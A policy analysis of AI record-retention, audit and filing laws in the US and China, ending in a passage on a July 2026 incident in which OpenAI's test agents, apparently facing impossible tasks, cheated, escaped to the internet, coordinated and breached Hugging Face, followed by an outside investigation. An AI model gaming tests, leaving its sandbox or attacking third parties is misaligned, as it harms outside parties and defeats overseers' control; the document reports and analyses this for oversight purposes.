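Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for reasons other than record-keeping. In the passages of his veto message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He convened a working group, and SB 53 followed its recommendations with what the committee called a "light-touch" approach, requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk without prescribing standards.

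The committee recommended adding annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the July draft, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended.

Hochul's reason for the change was that the June text would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the ban on releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk", but a poor reason to drop the test-record clause. That clause specified the records, the level of detail and the retention period, and was more specific about time than the clause that replaced it.

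Uniformity is a better argument for the change, because a developer that operates in both states can now write one framework and one transparency report, with the same definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident. But New York could have aligned its definitions with California's and kept the test-record duty, much as it kept its shorter deadline for incident reports. The Wiley alert concludes that the remaining differences produce a separate state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law.

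There is also a political argument for lighter duties, since a retention duty in a vetoed bill preserves no records. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observes that the heaviest state proposals failed while moderate ones became law. This explains why Wiener started again with a smaller bill, but it does not show that the larger one, SB 1047, failed because of its record clauses. SB 1047 also had mandatory audits, a shutdown requirement and a new state board, each a bigger burden than keeping files.

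*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues against using SB 53's narrower model nationally. It objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The retention clause makes this worse, because by the time a journalist or whistleblower gives the Attorney General a reason to investigate, the developer may have lawfully deleted the test records that would confirm or refute their account.

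Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in a later report, *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November. They call SB 53 a critical first step. They see its purpose as producing evidence for later policy by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and having government check the claims. They conclude that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

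One of the group's writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Some readers will discount the praise for that reason, though the recommendations would increase scrutiny of both companies.

The record rules are weakest on verification. Checking what a company claimed about a model in 2028 requires the 2028 test results, which SB 53 allows the company to discard. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot close this gap itself, because the only regulations SB 53 expressly lets it make concern federal incident-reporting rules that could stand in for the state's. The legislature would have to amend the act. New York's office must report to the governor and legislative leaders every year from 2028, including any changes to the law that it recommends, and could use the first report to recommend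 restoring the test-record duty.

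## Audit laws and bills in Illinois, California and the US Congress

In 2026, the year New York dropped its requirement that developers keep test records, Illinois adopted outside audits as another way to check developers' claims. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July. The act made Illinois the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California passed two laws on AI auditors two months later, and a bill in Congress would require audits nationwide and override much of the state legislation.

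### How an audit puts pressure on records

An auditor can test a claim only against evidence that still exists. Suppose the invented company's framework promises that a safety committee will review the test results before each release, and in October 2028 an auditor asks whether the committee did so before 1 March. Dated minutes would largely settle the question. Without them, the auditor must rely on the memories of people who want the company to pass. A company that expects this question every year has a reason to take minutes and keep them until the audit is finished, even if no law mentions minutes.

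This pressure doesn't cover every record an investigator might want. The framework doesn't have to mention staff chat, and the company's chat system deletes messages after 90 days, so an auditor who visits once a year would find only about a quarter of that year's messages. The engineer's message of 10 February 2028 would still exist if the auditor came in April, but would be gone by October.

### The Illinois audit

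SB 315 requires audits from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. It does not set a month for the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an intermediate version of the bill, has the auditor test compliance with all of section 10. That section requires the company to follow its framework and publish transparency reports, and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban gives the auditor a reason to examine more than the published documents. If the company announced that the risk was acceptable, the engineer's message would help show whether the announcement was misleading. The duty to report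 incidents to the state is in section 15, so the auditor need not decide whether the company should have reported the monitoring failure.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. The text does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself. If a message had been deleted before the audit, the auditor would have no express right to question the engineer who wrote it.

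The developer may also restrict how the auditor takes notes and whether the auditor may copy, keep or remove materials. It has good reason to, because a thief could learn a lot from an auditor's copy of a weapons-related test. But the restrictions could leave the auditor with few working papers, the notes and copies that show how an auditor reached a conclusion. SB 315 does not require the auditor to keep any, though its drafters evidently expected some to exist, because the bill exempts working papers from public-records requests if they reach state officials.

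The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied with section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and its rationale
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real responsibility for them
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature

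SB 315 comes closest to requiring a reason for a particular decision in its item on deviations. If the company skipped its committee review to meet the release date, the report should explain why. The report need not give the committee's reasons if the committee met, heard about the monitoring software and approved the release anyway, because the company followed its procedure.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can also request the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

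In Illinois, the developer must keep the auditor's unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". New York repealed a similar formula for test records, but the Illinois formula covers only the auditor's report. The phrase "a frontier model" is ambiguous, because the audit concerns a company that may sell several models. Suppose the invented company receives its first report on 1 December 2028. If the phrase means the model the company withdrew on 1 March 2030, the company may discard the report on 1 March 2035. If it means any of the company's models, the five years begin only once the company has stopped offering all of them.

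Section 10 doesn't require the company to keep the records that the auditor examined. Its other retention rule repeats California's requirement to keep redacted information for five years, and neither says when the five years begin. The auditor can check that the company still has the redacted passages, but nobody in California has a specific duty to do so.

The penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They cover failing to have the audit, but the listed violations do not expressly include discarding the report. Summaries of the later versions agree with the engrossed text on the main points. National Law Review describes the same independence rule, deadlines and penalties in the signed act, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the final bill sets retention requirements for audit results.

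### California's rules for auditors

One of California's two laws of 9 September 2026 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, but neither law requires any developer to have an audit.

Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. In an earlier version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the registration system would have opened two years sooner.

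A registered auditor must keep, for at least ten years, whatever it gave the company under the law, including its report, and "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results". The law does not specify when the ten years begin, although the date of the report is the obvious choice. An auditor that breaks the rule can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. Accounting firms may follow their own professional standards on independence and the contents of reports, but the law does not exempt them from the ten-year requirement.

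The auditor must also describe "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to it. If the company's chat history went back only 90 days and the auditor needed more, the report would have to disclose the gap. A later investigator would then know that the auditor had needed the missing messages.

The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not review a system or control that it materially designed for the company. It also may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous twelve months.

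Illinois requires an audit but does not require the auditor to keep a file. California's file requirement may fill that gap, although California does not require the audit itself. A developer that operates in both states will probably use one framework for both, so an auditor who tests it for Illinois will also be examining controls the company needs to comply with California's SB 53. If the auditor works in California, the ten-year rule would then seem to apply. An auditor could dispute this because the text does not address audits that another state requires. In any case, an audit in 2028 would be too early for the rule to apply.

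Senate Bill 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set out, by 1 January 2028, how an auditor can become a designated independent verification organization, a body with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, emphasises that the scheme is voluntary. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) has no general retention period for these organizations' evidence. However, the agency must consider "failure to maintain adequate documentation" when deciding whether to suspend an organization, and each organization must keep for five years anything it redacts from its annual report to the state.

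An early version of SB 813 would have given a developer a complete defence to a claim for injury or damage if an approved body had certified its model. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. The company's own records therefore matter more in court, because a customer who sues in 2031 can still argue that the auditor never saw the engineer's message. The Assembly passed the enacted version by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

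### What financial auditors must keep

California's ten-year retention period is longer than the one for financial audits in the United States. Under Rule 2-06 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, accountants who audit listed companies must keep their working papers and related records for seven years after the audit ends. Congress ordered stricter retention in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Arthur Andersen destroyed its Enron documents. A knowing and wilful breach is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

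The financial rule covers more kinds of record, though. An auditor must keep correspondence and messages that contain conclusions, opinions or analyses related to the audit. On a significant matter, this includes information inconsistent with the auditor's final conclusion, and records of how colleagues resolved a difference in professional judgment. AB 1405 requires only the documentation needed to show the basis of the results. Suppose one member of an AI audit team wrote a memo saying that the monitoring failure made the company's transparency report misleading, and the team leader disagreed. A financial auditor would have to keep a record of a comparable dispute, but the AI auditor could argue that it need not keep the memo because the memo was not part of the basis for the results.

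Listed companies must also keep books and records that accurately reflect their transactions in reasonable detail, so a financial auditor who finds an unexplained payment can cite the company's duty to have recorded it. Frontier AI auditors have much less to cite, because SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 do not require developers to keep comparable records, such as complete test logs or minutes of release decisions.

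SB 315 might require auditors to document their work and retain the file. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the American accounting standards known by that name impose both duties. But those standards are for financial statements, and the Illinois courts would have to decide whether they bind someone who audits a frontier AI framework.

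### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated 22 July and sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, has the most demanding record duties of the American audit proposals. It sorts developers into three tiers by size, and each higher tier carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
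| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test covers some companies that the state laws treat as small, such as a laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years.

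The annual audit for large developers resembles the one in Illinois, with the same retention period for the report and the same power to restrict note-taking. The auditor gets access to personnel and systems as well as documents, so it could interview the engineer. But the audit tests only whether the company followed its framework, so the auditor would have less reason than in Illinois to ask whether a published statement was misleading.

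The bill fixes several defects in California's clause on redactions. The five-year retention period starts at publication. The company must also send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Department of Commerce, so the government would have the text even if the company lost it. A company that breaks either rule risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation.

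The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization with a federal licence. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only internally, whereas an ordinary auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time so that the company could not negotiate the wording before the Under Secretary saw it.

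Each report starts a written exchange. Suppose the bill were in force, the invented company were in the top tier, and the verifier delivered a report on 1 April 2028 that listed the monitoring failure as a deficiency. The company would have until 15 April to say in writing how it would respond to the deficiency. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was enough. By 1 May the company would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including that opinion. An investigator could then read a dated record of the deficiency, the company's response and the outside verifier's opinion. No other American text discussed so far would produce such a record. However, the exchange would come after the release on 1 March, and the bill does not generally require a verifier's approval before a release.

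Both the developer and the verifier must keep the unredacted report "and materials supporting the report" for at least five years after the assessment. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General may see these materials on request. The test results behind a finding would probably qualify as supporting materials, but evidence that the verifier never saw or did not use might not.

Under the bill's enforcement clause, a very large developer can face penalties of $1 million a day for breaching listed provisions, but the list omits the duties to keep supporting materials and to show them to officials. It does include the provision that lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, which a developer can hardly violate, so the list may contain a drafting error. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, but an order cannot restore deleted files. A verifier that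 failed to keep its records could lose its licence.

### Federal preemption and the White House Accord

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this section targets. The bill would presumably preempt their retention rules too.

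California's ten-year rule might survive, because AB 1405 binds auditors and the federal preemption clause protects developers. But the rule would probably apply to fewer frontier audits, because AB 1405 covers only audits of controls that state law requires, and the federal bill would remove much of that law.

| Audit regime | Developer must keep | Auditor must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Report, for deployment plus five years | No express duty |
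| California AB 1405 | No duty | Report and its basis, at least ten years |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Report, for deployment plus five years | No express duty |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Report and supporting materials, at least five years | The same |
| Financial audit of a listed company | Accurate books and records | Working papers and related records, seven years |

The bill's number was still blank in the July text. On 10 September, MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled, even though Governor Newsom and major AI companies were urging Congress to set national standards. MLex expected other states to follow California in 2027.

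On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, so the government could not fine a company for abandoning its outside audit. The board committee could be useful to an investigator, since boards usually keep minutes.

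### Whether audits reward paperwork

Critics of auditing argue that it leads organisations to produce documents that are easy to check. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, made this case in *The Audit Society* (1997). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents independent verification as an improvement on relying solely on what developers write, but the Illinois law is open to the same criticism because the developer still writes the framework against which the auditor tests it. A company that promises only "appropriate review" can pass with a one-page form, while a company that is probably safer can fail because it promised to investigate every failed test before release and did not do so.

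The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection to an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's account of the hearing, the Chamber's witness called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition testified for the bill, arguing that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. The comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because financial auditors can rely on detailed accounting rules and on their clients' duty to keep books, and even then they approved Enron's accounts.

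The FRONTIER Act would provide for stronger audits. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by promising almost nothing. A verifier with access to the company's systems could also run its own tests instead of reading about the company's. These provisions would apply fully only to the largest developers, and verifiers would have to compete with those developers for technical staff.

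Paperwork that a company produces for an auditor can also be useful. If an executive signs a form on 27 February 2028 confirming that she has read the test results, the form reveals little about her reasoning, but it establishes that she had the results three days before release. She can't easily claim later that nobody showed them to her.

The more serious worry is that audits will lead to fewer written records. An engineer who knows that an outsider may read her messages might call instead, and a company might delete messages after 30 days instead of 90. Illinois law prevents neither. California's rule on gaps in the evidence offers a partial remedy if one audit report serves both states. The auditor would have to disclose that messages it needed were missing, and Illinois would require the company to publish the report. The company could redact that disclosure to protect trade secrets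 or security, but not to avoid embarrassment about its deletion policy.

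## China's algorithm filing and log-retention rules

China requires companies to send documents to the government when they offer certain AI services to the public, and to keep network logs for at least six months. In Europe and the United States, developers mostly hold their own safety records and show them to officials or auditors on request. China's filing rules depend on whether a service could influence public opinion, regardless of training compute, so they can cover a small chatbot. The generative AI rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even if it is very large.

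Companies often confuse the algorithm filing with the filing for generative AI services. They file a description of the algorithm after the service launches, but the generative AI filing requires a security assessment and in practice comes before launch.

### The algorithm filing

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, lists the five types they cover: algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or make dispatching decisions. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover technology that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. Both the company that offers the service and its "technical supporter", the company that supplies the technology, must make a filing.

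A company must file only if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". According to 王 and 杨 in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, the regulator's definition covers forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and similar services, and any other service that lets the public express opinions or could mobilise people to act. The two lawyers advise companies to read this broadly and assume that almost any information service for the public qualifies.

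Article 24 of the 2022 rules gives the company ten working days from launch to file. According to Guangzhou's official filing guide, the company must submit four documents: a letter of commitment, a statement on how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text it proposes to publish. If the file is complete, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The company must report changes within ten working days.

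If the invented company had launched its model in China on 1 March 2028, it would have had until 15 March to file. It could therefore have done its self-assessment after deciding to release the model.

### A public entry, field by field

The video platform Youku publishes its filed entries in *优酷算法推荐服务公示*. Its search algorithm has seven fields:

| Field | Youku's entry, summarised |
|---|---|
| Name | Youku information retrieval algorithm |
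| Type | Search and filtering |
| Filing number | 110108381509704220013 |
| Basic principle | Predicts which videos or services match the user's search words |
| Operating mechanism | Finds candidates through a text index and a neural network, using features of the search words, the videos and the person's use of Youku, then varies the results so that similar items do not crowd together |
| Where Youku uses it | The search box and similar functions |
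| Purpose | To help people find a video quickly |

The number's first six digits are the administrative code for Haidian, a district of Beijing. The "04" near the end probably stands for search and filtering, the fourth type of algorithm in the rules, since Youku's personalisation algorithm, the second type, has "02" in the same place. The next two digits, "22", are presumably the year.

A user can learn from this entry that her Youku history affects her search results. The entry for the personalisation algorithm is more specific, and lists sex, age, region, viewing records and search records among the data Youku uses. Neither entry gives test results, known defects, a version number or the date of the last change. An outsider who read the search entry in 2026 could not tell whether it still described the algorithm in use.

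### The generative AI filing

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, added the second filing. Article 17 requires a company whose service has the same opinion-shaping potential to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing. Officials developed a separate procedure from this article, called large-model filing. The company applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes the application to the national office.

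| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI services, and technical supporters of deep synthesis | A company that offers a generative AI service to the public |
| When | Within ten working days of launch | In practice, before launch |
| What the public sees | A short description of the algorithm | Little more than the model, company, location, number and date |
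| What the regulator also receives | Letter of commitment, statement on security management, self-assessment | Application form, security self-assessment, service agreement, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords, test questions |

A generative AI provider may have to complete both. A company whose product only calls a model that has already completed the national procedure can use a simpler local registration. Every product already online must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

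By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 products had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals do not equal the number of models or companies (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026). Earlier figures are in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

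| Date | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC publishes algorithm filings separately. Digital Policy Alert's *Published fifth CAC domestic deep synthesis service algorithm filing list* tracks the deep synthesis batches, which came out about every two months in 2025.

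In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing information of only one generative AI service. Developers update their models far more often than that, so the public list is evidently not a history of model versions, although companies may report some updates that do not appear on it.

### What the security assessment tests

The current national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since 1 November 2025. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, and appears to keep its main tests. The figures in this section come from the 2024 document. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, but a company that ignored it would struggle to get a filing number.

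The assessment starts with the sources of the training data. Before collecting from a source, the company must sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The company must have licences for open-source data, contracts for data it buys, and records of what it collected itself. These records would help an outsider find out what went into a model, which is often hard to tell from the model alone.

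The company then tests samples of the data and the model's answers:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
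| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model that refused every political question could pass the first of the last two tests but would fail the second, because the bank of questions it should answer includes questions about China's political system, history and culture.

Fixed pass marks make results easier to compare than under the EU AI Act or SB 53, which let developers choose their own metrics, but they also leave room for selective reporting. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions in the long run has about a one-in-ten chance of refusing at least 285 of 300 drawn at random from a much larger bank, which is enough to pass. If the company tested five separate samples and submitted only the best result, that chance would rise to about 40%. The regulator would need a record of all five runs to detect this.

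An official could learn much from such a file about what the company knew of its model's answers, but less about other dangers. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability. The engineer's finding about the monitoring software fits none of these groups, so the company could pass every test without mentioning it.

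### What companies must log

The general log-retention rule is Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires network operators to monitor and record "network operational status and cybersecurity incidents" and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months (CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The Chinese text in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* also sets six months as a minimum (不少于六个月). Older guides cite the rule as Article 21, its number before the amendment. The EU has the same minimum for high-risk AI systems, but the Chinese rule covers networks generally.

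The AI rules add duties for particular records:

| Rule | Record | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rules, Article 28 | Network logs | "According to law", no number |
| Deep synthesis rules, Article 16 | Log information | As other laws require, no number |
| Generative AI measures, Article 14 | Records of illegal activity by users and of the provider's response | No number |
| Labelling measures, Article 9 | Logs of who received content without a visible AI label | At least six months |

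If an article does not specify a retention period, the Cybersecurity Law's six-month minimum applies to anything that counts as a network log. This minimum probably does not cover every prompt and answer, because a log of network operations might show when someone used a chatbot without recording the chatbot's answers. Article 14 requires more detailed records, but only once the provider discovers that a user is breaking the law.

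Rules on human-like interaction have applied since 15 July 2026. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions and virtual relationships as examples. The December 2025 draft required providers to keep network logs according to law, again without specifying a retention period, and to let users delete their conversations. A companion service is a network operator in any case, so the six-month minimum applies to its network logs. If a user deletes a conversation, however, the remaining log may show only that the conversation took place.

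The general rule might have preserved some evidence of what the engineer saw. Suppose the company tested its model on a network in China and the monitoring software stopped on 9 February 2028. The stoppage arguably belongs in the record of the network's operational status, which the company would have had to keep until 9 August. The company could still have deleted her message asking for the stoppage to go into the safety report on 10 May, because a staff chat is not obviously a network log. An investigator who arrived in July could then have learned that the software had stopped, but not that anyone had asked to report it.

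### Tracing users and controlling content

Under China's labelling rules, records can link a piece of content to a person. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to add a visible label to AI-generated content and a hidden one to the file's metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The hidden label identifies the provider and the item. Users may request a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves.

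If such a video later spreads as a false news report, officials can read the provider's name in the metadata and ask the provider who received the video. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law requires services that offer messaging or let people publish information to obtain their users' true identities, so the provider may be able to give a real name. Article 30 requires network operators to assist the police and state security agencies. This method fails if someone has removed the metadata or if the provider has lawfully deleted the log before the police begin investigating.

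Records kept under China's rules are often meant to reveal users' conduct, whereas the EU's event logs are mainly for monitoring a system. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require records about users.

The authorities have been open about their interest in content. The day before the recommendation rules took effect, the CAC highlighted its focus on companies that can influence public opinion, according to TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022). The generative AI measures require providers to respect "socialist core values" and avoid prohibited content. The advocacy group Human Rights in China argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are becoming part of the design and operation of AI systems. The refusal tests support that view, because developers have to train or filter their models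 to pass them.

The rules also have aims familiar to European and American regulators. The recommendation rules restrict unfair price discrimination, require a way to turn off personalisation, and protect children and older people. Incident reporting also combines such protections with political aims. According to Mondaq, guidance from September 2025 classes both mass data leaks and serious violations of socialist core values as incidents of at least the "relatively large" grade. Separate rules give most network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident of that grade to the provincial office. California and New York allow far longer, but they define a reportable incident much more narrowly.

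### How deep the filings go

Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether an algorithm filing is only a notification or works more like a licence. If it is a notification, the authority needs to check that the file is complete and record it. If the authority can in effect stop a service by withholding a filing number, the filing is closer to a licence, and the company has a stronger claim to reasons for a refusal. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that it is a notification. He also finds that the rules leave the required contents unclear and lack a proper mechanism for publishing the information.

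*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), a study of generative AI filings, finds that authorities do too little to carry out their filing duties and that the supporting rules are incomplete. It recommends clearer review standards for different kinds of algorithm, random inspections after filing, and sharing of filed information between agencies. Inspections would help most with accuracy, because an official who has only the company's self-assessment can more easily check whether it is complete than whether it is true.

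Article 19 of the generative AI measures also requires a provider under inspection to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. But the measures set no period for keeping the underlying test results or internal discussions, so the regulator may still hold a company's self-assessment long after the company has deleted the evidence for it.

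Newer rules on AI ethics review may produce better evidence of decisions. Ten government departments issued the measures on 2 April 2026, and *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026) describes them as turning abstract principles into procedures that others can check. The August 2025 draft, as summarised by Mondaq, included log management and model robustness among the subjects of review, and required a second review by experts for some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems. A review file could show who had examined a risk and what they concluded, which neither of the two filings requires.

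### How officials enforce the rules

Officials have concentrated on missing filings and prohibited content. In an early sign of this, a leading app store removed almost 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023 because they lacked the necessary permits, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). Mondaq's review of 2025 found that local penalties mainly concerned content safety and filing.

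In April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign whose first phase targeted unfiled models, weak content review, unsafe training data and missing labels, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦就AI應用亂象開展四個月整治行動，關注AI數據投毒等問題* (2026). etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That figure covers all violations, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing. Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store, so a missing filing number is a commercial problem even for a company that regulators have not noticed.

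Regulators have also targeted large companies. That same month, the CAC had local officials summon the operators of three ByteDance products over inadequate labelling, order corrections and issue warnings, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026).

The fines for breaking the filing rules are small. Under the 2022 rules, a company that refuses to correct a missing filing, or whose violation is serious, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), unless another law sets a different penalty. Removal from an app store would cost most companies far more. A company that files false material can lose its filing, but the published accounts of these campaigns describe no penalty for inaccurate self-assessments or for deleting logs too early.

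## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of the evidence rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let outsiders examine many of its records, which makes it possible to compare the evidence investigators needed with the evidence the law required OpenAI to keep.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Some of its tasks were impossible, and many agents that received one looked for a way to cheat. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, they reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

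Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. Staff found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

### What the outside investigators received

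*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The findings come from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

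| Evidence | What the investigators received | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning | About 1,300 | Most lacked a little activity, and none gave the time of each action |
| Message board | About 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, with roughly 63,000 separate messages | Some agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Infrastructure data | Datasets that OpenAI supplied on request | No direct access |
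| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers | OpenAI's own response was outside the agreed scope |
| The internal model behind most of the attack | No access | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |

According to The Decoder, METR had said in an earlier post that a thorough independent investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI allowed the interviews and eventually provided nearly complete transcripts of the attack. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the less involved of the two models, but could not run the main one or search the training data.

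OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover its safeguards, its earlier incidents or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the terms, and it allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

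### How more records changed the findings

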